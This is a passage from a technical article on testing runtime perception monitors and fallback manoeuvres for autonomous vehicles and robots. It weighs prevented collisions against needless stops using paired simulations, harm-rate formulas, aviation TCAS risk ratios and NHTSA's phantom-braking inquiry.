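|---|---|---|
| Dangerous perception faults per million miles | 10 | 100 |
| In-time detection rate | 50% | 95% |
| Dangerous faults without an alarm in time, per million miles | 5 | 5 |

If such faults are equally likely to end in a crash in both fleets, the fleets have the same crash rate from this cause, even though K's monitor misses ten times the share of faults that L's does. Researchers who see only the crashes can't tell the fleets apart.

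Crash rates also leave out false alarms that don't lead to a crash, and those that do are hard to identify. Of roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were rear-end collisions. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much smaller for these collisions (48%) than for crashes at junctions (96%). Some of the rear-end collisions could in principle have followed needless braking by the Waymo, but the published totals don't show which vehicle was in front or why it slowed down.

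The European Commission's regulation requires driverless vehicles to log every emergency manoeuvre and fallback stop, with the time, position and, where appropriate, the reason. Dividing the number of fallback stops by the hours driven would give their hourly rate. The logs would omit faults that the monitor missed, because a fault that raises no alarm creates no entry. To find those faults, the operator has to save random stretches of ordinary driving and check them afterwards with slower, more accurate software or human labellers.

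## Testing the monitor together with its fallback

Recorded drives show when a monitor would raise alarms, but not whether the fallbacks would prevent harm. To test that, the alarms have to trigger the fallbacks and change how the vehicle drives. Testers usually run these closed-loop tests in a simulator, where they can repeat the same near-accident without hurting anyone.

### Running each scenario three times

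The test repeats every scenario and changes only the monitor:

1. Choose the scenarios, including plenty of ordinary driving without perception faults. Fix the weather, the starting positions, the traffic and the random seeds from which the simulator generates chance events.
2. Run each scenario without a monitor.
3. Run it with the monitor and its fallback, at a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. Run it with a perfect monitor, which reads the true perception error from the simulator and triggers the fallback at the first faulty frame.
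5. Compare the runs scenario by scenario.

| Without a monitor | With the monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | Harm prevented |
| Harm | Harm | Harm missed |
| No harm | Fallback, no harm | Needless fallback |
| No harm | Fallback, then harm | Harm caused by the fallback |
| No harm | No fallback, no harm | Undisturbed |

Here are imaginary results for 1,000 scenarios, of which 50 end in a collision without a monitor:

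| Outcome | Monitor under test | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 30 | 44 |
| Harm missed | 20 | 6 |
| Needless fallback | 90 | 25 |
| Harm caused by the fallback | 4 | 1 |
| Undisturbed | 856 | 924 |

With the monitor, 24 scenarios end in a collision instead of 50. The monitor prevents 30 collisions and causes 4 new ones, perhaps by stopping in front of a lorry, but the totals show only the net reduction of 26.

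The perfect monitor failed to prevent 6 collisions because the fallback was too slow or perception wasn't the cause, so a better monitor wouldn't help in those cases. It could help with roughly 14 of the 20 collisions the other monitor failed to prevent. The perfect monitor also triggered 25 needless fallbacks, because many perception faults end before they cause harm. Perfect perception, unlike a perfect monitor, would let the vehicle drive on without a fallback.

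Identical seeds don't guarantee identical scenarios. If all simulated road users draw from one sequence of random numbers, a single stop can change which number each of them gets next, and a distant pedestrian may then behave differently. Giving each road user a separate sequence avoids this. Running the scenarios twice without a monitor also helps, because any difference between the two runs is noise from the simulator.

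Some studies use a rule instead of a perfect monitor to exclude collisions that no braking could prevent. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which studies how an object detector should allocate its computation, ran 155 simulated routes with three seeds each. It excludes side and rear impacts, and collisions in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the speed in m/s. Braking could not have prevented most collisions on these routes.

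At 15 m/s, the limit is 2.9 seconds. By the lead-time formula above, full braking for a stationary obstacle only has to begin 1.25 seconds before the projected impact, so the rule probably excludes some collisions that prompt braking would have prevented.

### Why replaying a recording is not enough

An alarm that triggers the fallback changes how the vehicle moves, and so which images its camera captures next. Suppose the shadow of a wide bridge causes a false alarm in the example vehicle's monitor along a 30-metre stretch of road. In a recording, the vehicle drives through the shadow in two seconds, and the tester notes one short false alarm. If the alarm triggers the fallback, the vehicle stops after 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres, still in the shadow. The monitor keeps receiving the same image, so the alarm doesn't end and the vehicle stays where it is.

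A replay can also be too pessimistic. A vehicle that slows down gets more frames of an obstacle before reaching it, so its detector may recover in time. And a replay can't show harm caused by the fallback, because the recorded vehicle didn't perform one.

### Keeping a fallback available at every step

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) designs a monitor, a fallback and a normal controller together. Its main test is a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway and must stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from that line and its heading. A perception fault is an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop using only its speed, which other sensors measure correctly even when the camera is useless.

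The design starts from a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely without its perception system. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it stands still on the runway. For a delivery drone, they might be all positions on the ground except on a road.

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step it computes two plans:

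- The normal plan pursues the task and uses the camera's estimates.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable measurements. It has to stay within the safety limits for every disturbance and every perception error that the design tolerates.

Both plans must begin with the same action, so the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after carrying it out. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller continues with the previous step's fallback plan instead of making a new one from a position estimate that may be wrong.

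Sinha and colleagues show why this matters with a simulated drone that loses its vision on the way across a road. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault crash-landed on the road. Their new controller slowed down before the road and crossed only after it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Both drone tests of the new controller used a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the fault detection.

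### Calibrating on the first faulty step

The guarantee requires an alarm no later than the first faulty step. The monitor's score is the error with which a second network reproduces the camera image, similar to the driving monitor of Stocco and colleagues. Its threshold comes from conformal prediction, applied as follows:

1. Record a number of runs with a perfect monitor that triggers the fallback at the first faulty step.
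2. From each run with a fault, keep only the score at that step. Call this set of scores A, and let |A| be their number.
3. In a new run, compare each score with A. Raise the alarm if the share of A above the current score is small enough, roughly 1 − δ or less, where δ is the chosen risk tolerance.

Using one score per run solves the problem that neighbouring frames resemble each other. The runs are independent, so these scores are too. The chance that a run with a fault gets no alarm by the first faulty step is then at most

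δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the first faulty steps in calibration and in operation. It is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it is zero if they are the same. (One sentence in the paper presents the first two terms as the chance of a timely alarm, but they limit the chance of a miss.)

Suppose calibration produced 50 faulty runs and the limit is 10%. The monitor then uses δ = 0.10 − 1/51 = 0.08, so it raises an alarm for any score above the fifth lowest of the 50. If a new fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it takes one of the lowest five places is 5/51, or 9.8%.

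The method needs at least 10 faulty runs for a limit of 10%, and 20 for a limit of 5%. With fewer, the monitor would raise an alarm all the time. For the example vehicle to meet the EU's indicative target, its monitor can miss at most one dangerous fault in 1,000, and the method would need at least 1,000 faulty runs for that limit. At one dangerous fault per 100 hours, collecting them would take 100,000 hours of driving unless testers provoked the faults.

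TV is usually unknown and can easily be the largest term. If a fifth of the faults in operation are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, TV is at least 0.2, and a 10% limit becomes at least 30%. The TV term disappears if developers calibrate with the controller used in operation and the environment stays the same. The guarantee holds even if the score is unrelated to perception errors, but the monitor would then raise many false alarms.

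### Results on the runway

The perception network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In each of 20 demonstration runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway. Sinha and colleagues then used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, with random weather that could worsen at any time.

- The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk tolerance.
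- The rate of fallbacks without any perception fault was close to zero for tolerances down to 5%.
- With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.
- Over 80% of the runs in which the fallback triggered would otherwise have ended in failure.

The last result comes from the paired comparison described above, which continues the same runs without the fallback. It means that up to a fifth of the fallbacks were needless, even though there were almost no false alarms. In the runs with needless fallbacks, the perception error exceeded the tolerance, but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without them.

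No aircraft left the runway even though the monitor was allowed to miss 10% of faults. This is possible because an alarm that comes one step late counts as a miss, yet an aircraft near the centre line can often still stop in time. The guarantee is therefore stricter than it needs to be to prevent harm.

It also depends on strong assumptions. Developers have to know how the aircraft moves and how large the disturbances can get, and the calibration runs must include real failures of the perception system. The fallback's own measurements must always be correct, and a safe fallback plan must exist at the start. A stopped aircraft must also be safe. An aircraft stopped on an active runway isn't safe for long, so the recovery set is a simplification even in this example.

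The system never resumes normal operation after an alarm, which is its most serious practical limit. With 30 false alarms an hour, the example vehicle would drive for two minutes on average and then stop permanently. Allowing it to restart would require a new statistical analysis because the guarantee covers only one fallback per run.

### Fallbacks chosen by foundation models

Braking to a stop is a poor fallback for a drone, which has to land somewhere. Some researchers therefore let foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, choose the fallback, but these models take seconds to answer.

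AESOP, the method in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), uses a fast detector to flag unusual scenes. A language model then decides whether the drone should continue or land in one of several prepared areas. The controller allows 1.5 seconds for the answer and keeps the landing areas reachable during that time, mostly by slowing the drone. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the area that the language model chose every time. A version that did not account for the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that began planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%.

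These percentages measure whether the drone carried out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, the best language model called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A full test would also measure how such errors affect the landing.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which does the slow work before any alarm. While a drone flies normally, one model finds possible landing spots, such as empty roofs, and another lists dangers to avoid, such as fire or people. After an alarm, the drone only has to plan a path to one of those spots that stays away from the dangers.

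In the CARLA simulator, FORTRESS found and followed a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, something dangerous occupied every roof. The two baselines, AESOP and Safe-Lang, were adapted from earlier methods and used the same landing spots and path planner. AESOP led the drone towards fire engines and rooftop parties, while Safe-Lang kept away from all objects and often found no path at all. The paper's text doesn't state the number of runs.

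Every run began after the alarm, so this experiment tests only the fallback, not the monitor. The path planner took an average of 1.3 seconds on the drone's own computer. That delay is acceptable for a drone that can hover, but the example vehicle would travel 19 metres in that time.

### Monitors that make a car brake

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that triggers braking to a standstill. The monitor uses the internal values of a driving network to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision, so it covers the plan as well as perception. The test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns real recordings into dangerous scenes with a stationary car, an oncoming car or one approaching from the side. UniAD, a driving network with its own collision avoidance, had a collision rate of 63.9%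 without the monitor and 23.7% with it.

That is a large effect, but a monitor has few chances to brake needlessly in a set of dangerous scenes. At a threshold that catches half of all collisions, 95% of the monitor's alarms in NeuroNCAP were correct. On ordinary recorded drives, the corresponding figure was 46.5% to 63.1%, depending on the driving network.

*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a perception monitor in the narrower sense. The monitor compares an object detector's output with a separate distance estimate from the same camera image, and the car slows down if the two disagree too much about nearby objects. In a simulated car park with bad weather and unusual obstacles, such as a cow, the monitor prevented over 80% of collisions. This result is closer to a demonstration than a measurement, because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the rate of needless braking.

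The most informative comparison is in *AutoAgent0* (2026), because it also counts routes that the car fails to finish. It ran the same driving model with several safety systems on 160 simulated routes, using the same seed and one run per route. Half of the routes contained an unusual hazard, and the other half were ordinary versions of the same routes. A route counted as successful only if the car finished it within three simulated minutes without a collision or other serious violation. The driving score gives partial credit for unfinished routes and deducts points for violations.

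| Added to the driving model | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Braking when another road user is too close | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Braking when the driving model is uncertain | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP, adapted to cars | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

The uncertainty monitor reduced the number of successful routes from 102 to 74. These averages don't show how many routes succeeded only with the monitor and how many succeeded only without it, which the paired comparison would. In one scene, the monitor's warning didn't last the three consecutive updates its filter required, and the car hit a pedestrian.

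The comparison isn't entirely fair to the simpler systems, because they could replace the driving model's plan only if AutoAgent0's plan checker scored their own plan higher. In a scene with animals crossing the road, the distance rule correctly requested braking, but the original plan scored higher and the car drove on. So a correct alarm may have no effect, and testers can discover this only by checking whether the vehicle carried out the fallback.

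AutoAgent0 checks each planned path against its own view of the scene. If it rejects all of them, a language model proposes other manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing the obstacle. Adding its parts one at a time had these effects, averaged over three runs per route on the full set of routes:

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
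| With the plan checker and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a corrected view of the scene as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With other manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with the true scene from the simulator | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The plan checker prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often stopped and had no way to continue. Better perception improved both measures. The additional manoeuvres helped the car finish more routes but nearly tripled its collisions.

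The last row is close to a run with a perfect monitor. Even with the true scene, about one route in ten failed, so the plan checker, the manoeuvres or the driving model must have caused those failures.

### Was it better than simply being cautious?

A test that counts only collisions should include an always-cautious policy as a baseline, because a monitor could reduce collisions just by making the car slow down or stop more often. Such a baseline is rare. Sinha and colleagues spend one sentence dismissing a monitor that always raises an alarm, and don't run it. FuzzRisk compares its car only with one that has no monitor. Xiong and colleagues list five other ways to estimate risk as comparisons, but not constant braking, which would probably have avoided many of the collisions with stationary cars.

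The nearest thing to an always-cautious policy is an experiment in *AutoAgent0* that varied the strictness of the plan checker on 34 routes:

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 (used in the paper) | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but the car failed to finish 12 of the 34 routes in time. The differences in collisions between 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 are probably noise, since the count fell from four to two and then rose to five as the checker became stricter.

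A fair cautious baseline should add as much travel time as the monitor does. If the monitor's needless stops make a trip 20% longer, testers could compare the monitored vehicle with one that has no monitor but drives slowly enough to take 20% longer too. If the vehicle without a monitor has no more collisions than the monitored one, the monitor isn't worth having.

Random alarms make another useful baseline. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robot arms by estimating how much stopping and starting again would have helped or hurt each attempt. For one combination of robot software and test tasks, alarms from a monitor modelled on SAFE were no better timed than random ones. Another monitor raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful attempts but still did more harm than good. Among attempts where the robot simply continued and researchers could determine both the time of the alarm and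 the point at which stopping would have helped, each monitor's alarm came after that point more than half the time.

*RESCUE* also found that a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data produced a 26.5% rate in the test. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) accordingly recommends setting thresholds on separate fault-free data and then testing with new seeds. That paper tests only how well the scores rank failures and treats the choice of a stopping policy as a separate problem.

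### How a simulator can mislead

Simulated faults are often unlike real ones. In the drone tests of Sinha and colleagues, the position estimate suddenly becomes a random value within 10 metres of the origin. A monitor would detect such a jump much more easily than an estimate that drifts slowly as fog thickens. It also matters where testers introduce the fault. If they delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, the camera image stays normal, so a monitor that checks images cannot detect the fault. If they add fog to the image instead, the change passes through the whole system, but the detector may still work correctly, a problem that also affects the simulated pedestrian crossing of Guerin and colleagues. Testers should therefore measure the resulting perception error and not assume that every degraded image causes one.

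A monitor trained to flag unfamiliar images may flag everything in a simulator, because the rendered images all look slightly artificial. In a test with many faults, it would then look excellent. A simple check is to recreate an ordinary recorded drive in the simulator and compare the monitor's scores on the rendered and original images. If the scores differ much, the threshold won't transfer to the road.

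*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) includes a good check of this kind for a driving network. It uses 24 reconstructed street scenes, each with and without an added stationary car. The network had a frontal collision in about one run in four without the added car and four in five with it. The added car might have looked artificial because nothing stood there in the original recording, so the study repeated the test with a vehicle that was already part of the scene. The network failed to avoid that vehicle too, so the added car's appearance can't be the whole explanation.

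Whether a fallback appears safe can depend on how other road users react. Suppose a car follows the example vehicle at the same speed, 15 metres behind, and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the following driver reacts within one second, the cars don't collide. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds, they collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s. A simulator with very attentive drivers would therefore record no harm from needless braking, however often it happens. A simulator that replays recorded traffic would overstate the harm, because the car behind doesn't react and drives into the stopped vehicle.

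The fallback itself can fail, though testers often assume it always works. A humanoid robot, for example, can't just switch off its motors in the middle of a step. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a simulated humanoid stopped successfully in 96.4% of attempts on movements unlike those in its training. At that rate, a robot with 30 false alarms an hour would fail to stop about once an hour. The paper also trains networks to estimate whether a stop will succeed, so the robot could check before relying on one.

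Computing time can distort a simulation just as it distorts a replay. AutoAgent0 plans 20 times per simulated second, which leaves 0.05 seconds for each plan. The driving model took a median of 0.4 seconds on shared computers, and a request to the language model took 4.7 seconds. Unless the simulated clock advances by the measured computing time, some runs that would have ended in a collision on the road may count as successful.

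*EvoEye* (2026) uses simulation to improve a monitor for driving software, but notes that simulators can't fully reproduce sensor behaviour, vehicle dynamics or traffic interactions. The monitor predicts danger over a fixed period ahead, which, according to the paper, doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

### Tests with real vehicles

On a closed course, testers can use a real vehicle with real brakes. They might smear dirt on the camera, or drive towards a foam car in low sun. The most useful results are measurements of values that testers would otherwise have to assume in simulation, such as the time from the alarm to full braking. If this were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the alarm deadline for a stopped car at 40 metres would move from 1.12 to 0.92 seconds. Testers can then rerun the simulations with the measured value. But a closed course allows few repetitions and has no ordinary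 traffic, and testers have to think of the faults themselves.

In a shadow-mode test, the monitor runs in a vehicle on public roads and logs its alarms without triggering the fallback. This gives false alarm rates for real images and faults, without the risk of needless braking. The test also records what happens after each alarm without the fallback, unless a human driver intervenes first. Like any other recording, it can't show what would have happened with the fallback.

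Testers can partly fill this gap by copying the scene at the moment of the alarm into a simulator, with the positions and speeds of all road users, and running the fallback from there. The faults and alarm times would then be real, and testers would only have to simulate the few seconds of braking and the reactions of the traffic behind.

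## Weighing prevented accidents against needless fallbacks

A paired test shows how many collisions a monitor prevents and how many it causes, but only in the scenarios that the testers chose, which contain far more faults than ordinary driving. To find out whether a monitor makes ordinary driving safer, developers have to combine these results with how often faults and false alarms occur on the road.

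### The harm rate with a monitor

The calculation needs six numbers:

- λ_f, the number of perception faults per hour
- p, the chance that a fault causes harm if no fallback follows
- d, the in-time detection rate
- s, the chance that the fallback prevents the harm after an alarm in time
- λ_a, the number of false alarms per hour
- q, the chance that a needless fallback causes harm

Without a monitor, perception faults cause λ_f·p harms an hour. The monitor catches a share d of the faults in time, and the fallback then works in a share s of those cases, so a share 1 − d·s of the original harm remains. Each false alarm triggers a needless fallback, which adds λ_a·q. The harm rate with the monitor is therefore

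H = λ_f·p·(1 − d·s) + λ_a·q.

The formula assumes that the monitor catches harmful faults as often as harmless ones. If it mostly catches the harmless ones, d has to be estimated from harmful faults alone. The formula also leaves out needless fallbacks during real faults that would have caused no harm, but these are so rare compared with false alarms that they hardly change the result.

The monitor reduces harm only if λ_a·q is smaller than λ_f·p·d·s. The break-even value of q is therefore

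q* = λ_f·p·d·s / λ_a.

### A higher AUROC and more collisions

Suppose the example vehicle could use either of two monitors, A and B, unrelated to the earlier pair with equal AUROCs. A has the higher AUROC because it ranks frames very well once a fault is well under way. But it often reacts late, and short disturbances set it off. It catches 40% of faults in time and raises 30 false alarms an hour. B catches 70% in time and raises one false alarm every two hours.

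The vehicle has one dangerous fault in 100 hours (λ_f = 0.01). Assume that one such fault in ten would end in a collision (p = 0.1), that the fallback works nine times out of ten (s = 0.9), and that one needless stop in 100,000 causes a collision (q = 10⁻⁵). Then

- no monitor: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 collisions an hour
- A: 0.001 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) + 30 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00064 + 0.0003 = 0.00094
- B: 0.001 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) + 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00037 + 0.000005 = 0.000375

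A prevents 36% of the collisions, but its false alarms cause nearly as many new ones, so the total falls by only 6%. B reduces the total by 62.5%.

The break-even q is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for A and 1.26 × 10⁻³ for B. A is no longer worthwhile if needless stops are 20% more dangerous than assumed, whereas B would still break even if one needless stop in 800 caused a collision. This difference matters because q is probably the least certain of the six numbers. If a car follows too closely at one stop in 100, and its driver reacts too late in one in 1,000 of those cases, q is 10⁻⁵. On a busy motorway where a car follows too closely at one stop in five, q would be 20 times higher.

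The other inputs matter too. This table gives collisions per 100,000 hours:

| Assumption changed | No monitor | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 37.5 |
| Needless stops ten times as dangerous (q = 10⁻⁴) | 100 | 364 | 42 |
| Faults ten times rarer (λ_f = 0.001) | 10 | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Half of all faults end in a collision (p = 0.5) | 500 | 350 | 185.5 |
| Fallback works half the time (s = 0.5) | 100 | 110 | 65.5 |

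In the third row, perception has improved, so monitor A has less harm to prevent, but its false alarms continue. It now makes the vehicle more than three times as dangerous as it would be without a monitor. Developers therefore have to repeat the calculation after every perception update, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Harms of unequal severity

So far, the formula counts every collision as one harm, whether it dents a bumper or kills someone. To account for severity, developers can multiply the first term by the average severity of a collision after a missed fault, and the second by that of a collision after a needless fallback. Only the ratio of the two severities affects the break-even point. If the rear-end collisions that follow needless stops are a tenth as severe as driving into a stopped car, A's break-even q rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and A looks clearly worthwhile.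 If a typical missed fault only damages a parked car, while a sudden stop in front of a lorry can kill, the break-even q falls instead.

The two kinds of harm can also fall on different people. A needless stop endangers the driver behind, who never agreed to rely on the monitor. A single total hides this, so it makes sense to publish both terms as well as their sum.

### Setting the threshold and choosing the fallback

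The formula also gives a rule for the alarm threshold. Lowering it raises both d and λ_a, and one more false alarm per hour is worth accepting if it raises d by at least

q / (λ_f·p·s) = 10⁻⁵ / 0.0009 = 0.011,

or about one percentage point. Suppose that B could run at three thresholds:

| B's threshold | Faults caught in time | False alarms per hour | Collisions per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
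| High | 70% | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Medium | 80% | 5 | 33 |
| Low | 85% | 20 | 43.5 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium gains 2.2 percentage points per extra false alarm an hour, while lowering it from medium to low gains only 0.3. The medium threshold is therefore the safest of the three, although it stops the vehicle ten times as often as the high one.

The best fallback also depends on the monitor. Hard braking is better than a milder response only when the monitor is usually right. Suppose the vehicle could slow gently instead of stopping, which works in only half the cases (s = 0.5) but is a tenth as likely to cause a collision (q = 10⁻⁶). With monitor A, the total falls from 94 to 83 collisions per 100,000 hours, because gentle slowing removes most of the harm from false alarms. With monitor B, the total rises from 37.5 to 65.

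### The system operating characteristic

Aviation engineers have weighed these outcomes for decades, because a cockpit alert can send an aircraft into the path of another. James Kuchar developed a way to plot the trade-off, the system operating characteristic (SOC), in a thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (Kuchar, 1995), and a paper the following year. It looks like an ROC curve but has different axes. As Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, explain, each point compares two possible futures from the moment of an alert:

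- horizontal axis: chance that the alert is unnecessary = 1 − chance of a collision without the alert
- vertical axis: chance that the alert is successful = 1 − chance of a collision with the alert

The ideal point is the top left corner, where a collision is certain without the alert and impossible with it. On the diagonal, the alert does not change the chance of a collision. Below the diagonal, the alert causes more collisions than it prevents.

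In this made-up case, the example vehicle may be approaching a stopped car that its detector has missed, and the evidence becomes clearer as it gets closer:

| Distance when the alarm comes | Collision without alarm | Collision with alarm | Point on the plot | Height above the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20% | 1% | (0.80, 0.99) | 0.19 |
| 30 m | 70% | 5% | (0.30, 0.95) | 0.65 |
| 20 m | 95% | 95% | (0.05, 0.05) | 0 |

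The vehicle needs 23 metres to stop, so an alarm at 20 metres comes too late, even though it is almost certainly justified. An alarm at 60 metres leaves enough room to stop but is probably unnecessary. An ROC curve can't show this difference because it plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and neither depends on stopping distance.

An alarm's height above the diagonal is how much it reduces the chance of a collision, so the sum of the heights of all alarms in an hour is the monitor's net benefit for that hour. An alarm raised in time for a real fault is p·s = 0.09 above the diagonal, and a false alarm is q below it. On average, monitor A's alarms are only 0.000002 above the diagonal, and monitor B's are 0.0012 above it.

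In an early application to road vehicles, *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) used the curves to evaluate a system that warns drivers of rear-end collisions. Uncertainty about how fast the driver would respond was the main factor in the system's performance, and the expected sensor errors hardly mattered.

Winder and Kuchar's earlier study, *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (2000), also compared alerting rules, for aircraft approaching parallel runways. One rule raises an alert as soon as an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the approach paths, whether or not it threatens another aircraft. Another predicts the aircraft's path and raises an alert only if that path leads to a near collision. A third delays the alert until the escape manoeuvre itself is about to become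 unsafe, at a collision risk of 0.001.

Most perception monitors resemble the first rule, since they respond to abnormal images or outputs whether or not harm would follow. The third rule would avoid many needless stops on empty roads, where stopping a second later is just as safe. But it requires accurate obstacle positions, which failing perception may not provide.

### Unresolved and induced risk

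Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues cockpit alerts to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers judge it by its risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

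The risk ratio is the sum of unresolved risk, which comes from near collisions that happen with or without the system, and induced risk, which comes from those that happen only with it. Measuring them takes the same kind of paired runs as the closed-loop test of a perception monitor. In the imaginary test with 50 collisions, the monitor failed to prevent 20 and caused 4, so its unresolved risk was 40%, its induced risk 8% and its risk ratio 48%. In the formula, unresolved risk is 1 − d·s, and induced risk is λ_a·q / (λ_f·p).

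*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters based on nine months of US radar data. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compared TCAS with a prototype of its successor, ACAS X.

| System | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS 7.1, both pilots follow the advice | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
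| TCAS 7.1, one pilot ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |
| TCAS, as tested by Holland and colleagues | 1.90% | 1.62% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X prototype | 0.67% | 0.81% | 1.48% |
| Imaginary monitor A | 64% | 30% | 94% |
| Imaginary monitor B | 37% | 0.5% | 37.5% |

(The parts that Holland and colleagues give for TCAS add up to 3.52%, slightly less than their total.)

TCAS has very different risk ratios in the two studies, although both used a model built from nine months of US radar data. The risk ratio also depends on the traffic. With a European model, the risk ratio of TCAS 7.1 when one pilot ignores the advice is 20.2%, about twice the US value. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to European aircraft climbing or descending in more encounters, which makes their altitude harder to predict. A risk ratio for a perception monitor would depend just as much on the choice of scenarios.

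Espindle and colleagues also ran the old and new versions of TCAS in the same encounters, which is a good way to test a monitor update. When one pilot ignored the advice, the new version prevented 187 near collisions per billion flight hours that occurred with the old one, but led to 6.3 that the old one would have prevented. The ratio is about 30 to 1, although the study's text gives it as 3.7.

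A risk ratio leaves out needless alerts that end harmlessly, so Holland and colleagues counted those separately. They ran both systems on more than 100,000 real encounters from busy US airports, where over 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. They also classified alerts by how much each disrupts a flight. An instruction to climb counts as disruptive, while advice to level off usually matches what the pilot was about to do. The first three versions of ACAS X raised fewer alerts than TCAS but more disruptive ones, so the developers added a penalty for large changes in vertical speed. The final prototype issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and fewer alerts overall, by 59% according to the paper's abstract and 50% according to its main text.

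The version adopted in international standards has a smaller safety gain than the prototype's 59%. It would reduce the chance of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1 and give fewer unnecessary alerts, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

Developers of perception monitors could likewise use two test sets, measuring the risk ratio on dangerous scenarios and needless alarms on ordinary recorded drives.

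### Unneeded braking on the road

There is little field evidence on how dangerous needless stops are. The largest public record concerns what drivers call phantom braking, when Tesla's driver assistance slows the car for no visible reason. The system brakes because it wrongly perceives a reason to slow down, not because a monitor has detected a perception failure, but the effect on the traffic behind is similar.

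NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about a group of cars it estimated at 416,000 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). When it closed the case on 29 June 2026, the inquiry covered 695,000 cars. According to the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lane.

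NHTSA identified no collisions. It gave three main reasons for closing the case:

- The braking didn't reduce the distance to the following car enough to cause a collision.
- Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, after Tesla updated its software in early 2022.
- The demonstrated hazard to drivers was low.

The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

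These numbers are counts of complaints, not rates. The document gives no mileage, and nobody knows how many events drivers didn't report. The count also depends heavily on who collects it: NHTSA received 1,182 reports, while Tesla had 25,731. Complaints to the agency coincided with a recall, media coverage and the opening of the inquiry. The later decline may reflect better software, but drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped bothering to report it.

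Even taken at face value, the record doesn't show whether a monitor like A is worthwhile. It contains 25,900 reports after removal of duplicates. If these were a random sample of needless braking, the absence of collisions would still be compatible with a collision risk of up to about one in 8,600, well above A's break-even point of one in 83,000.

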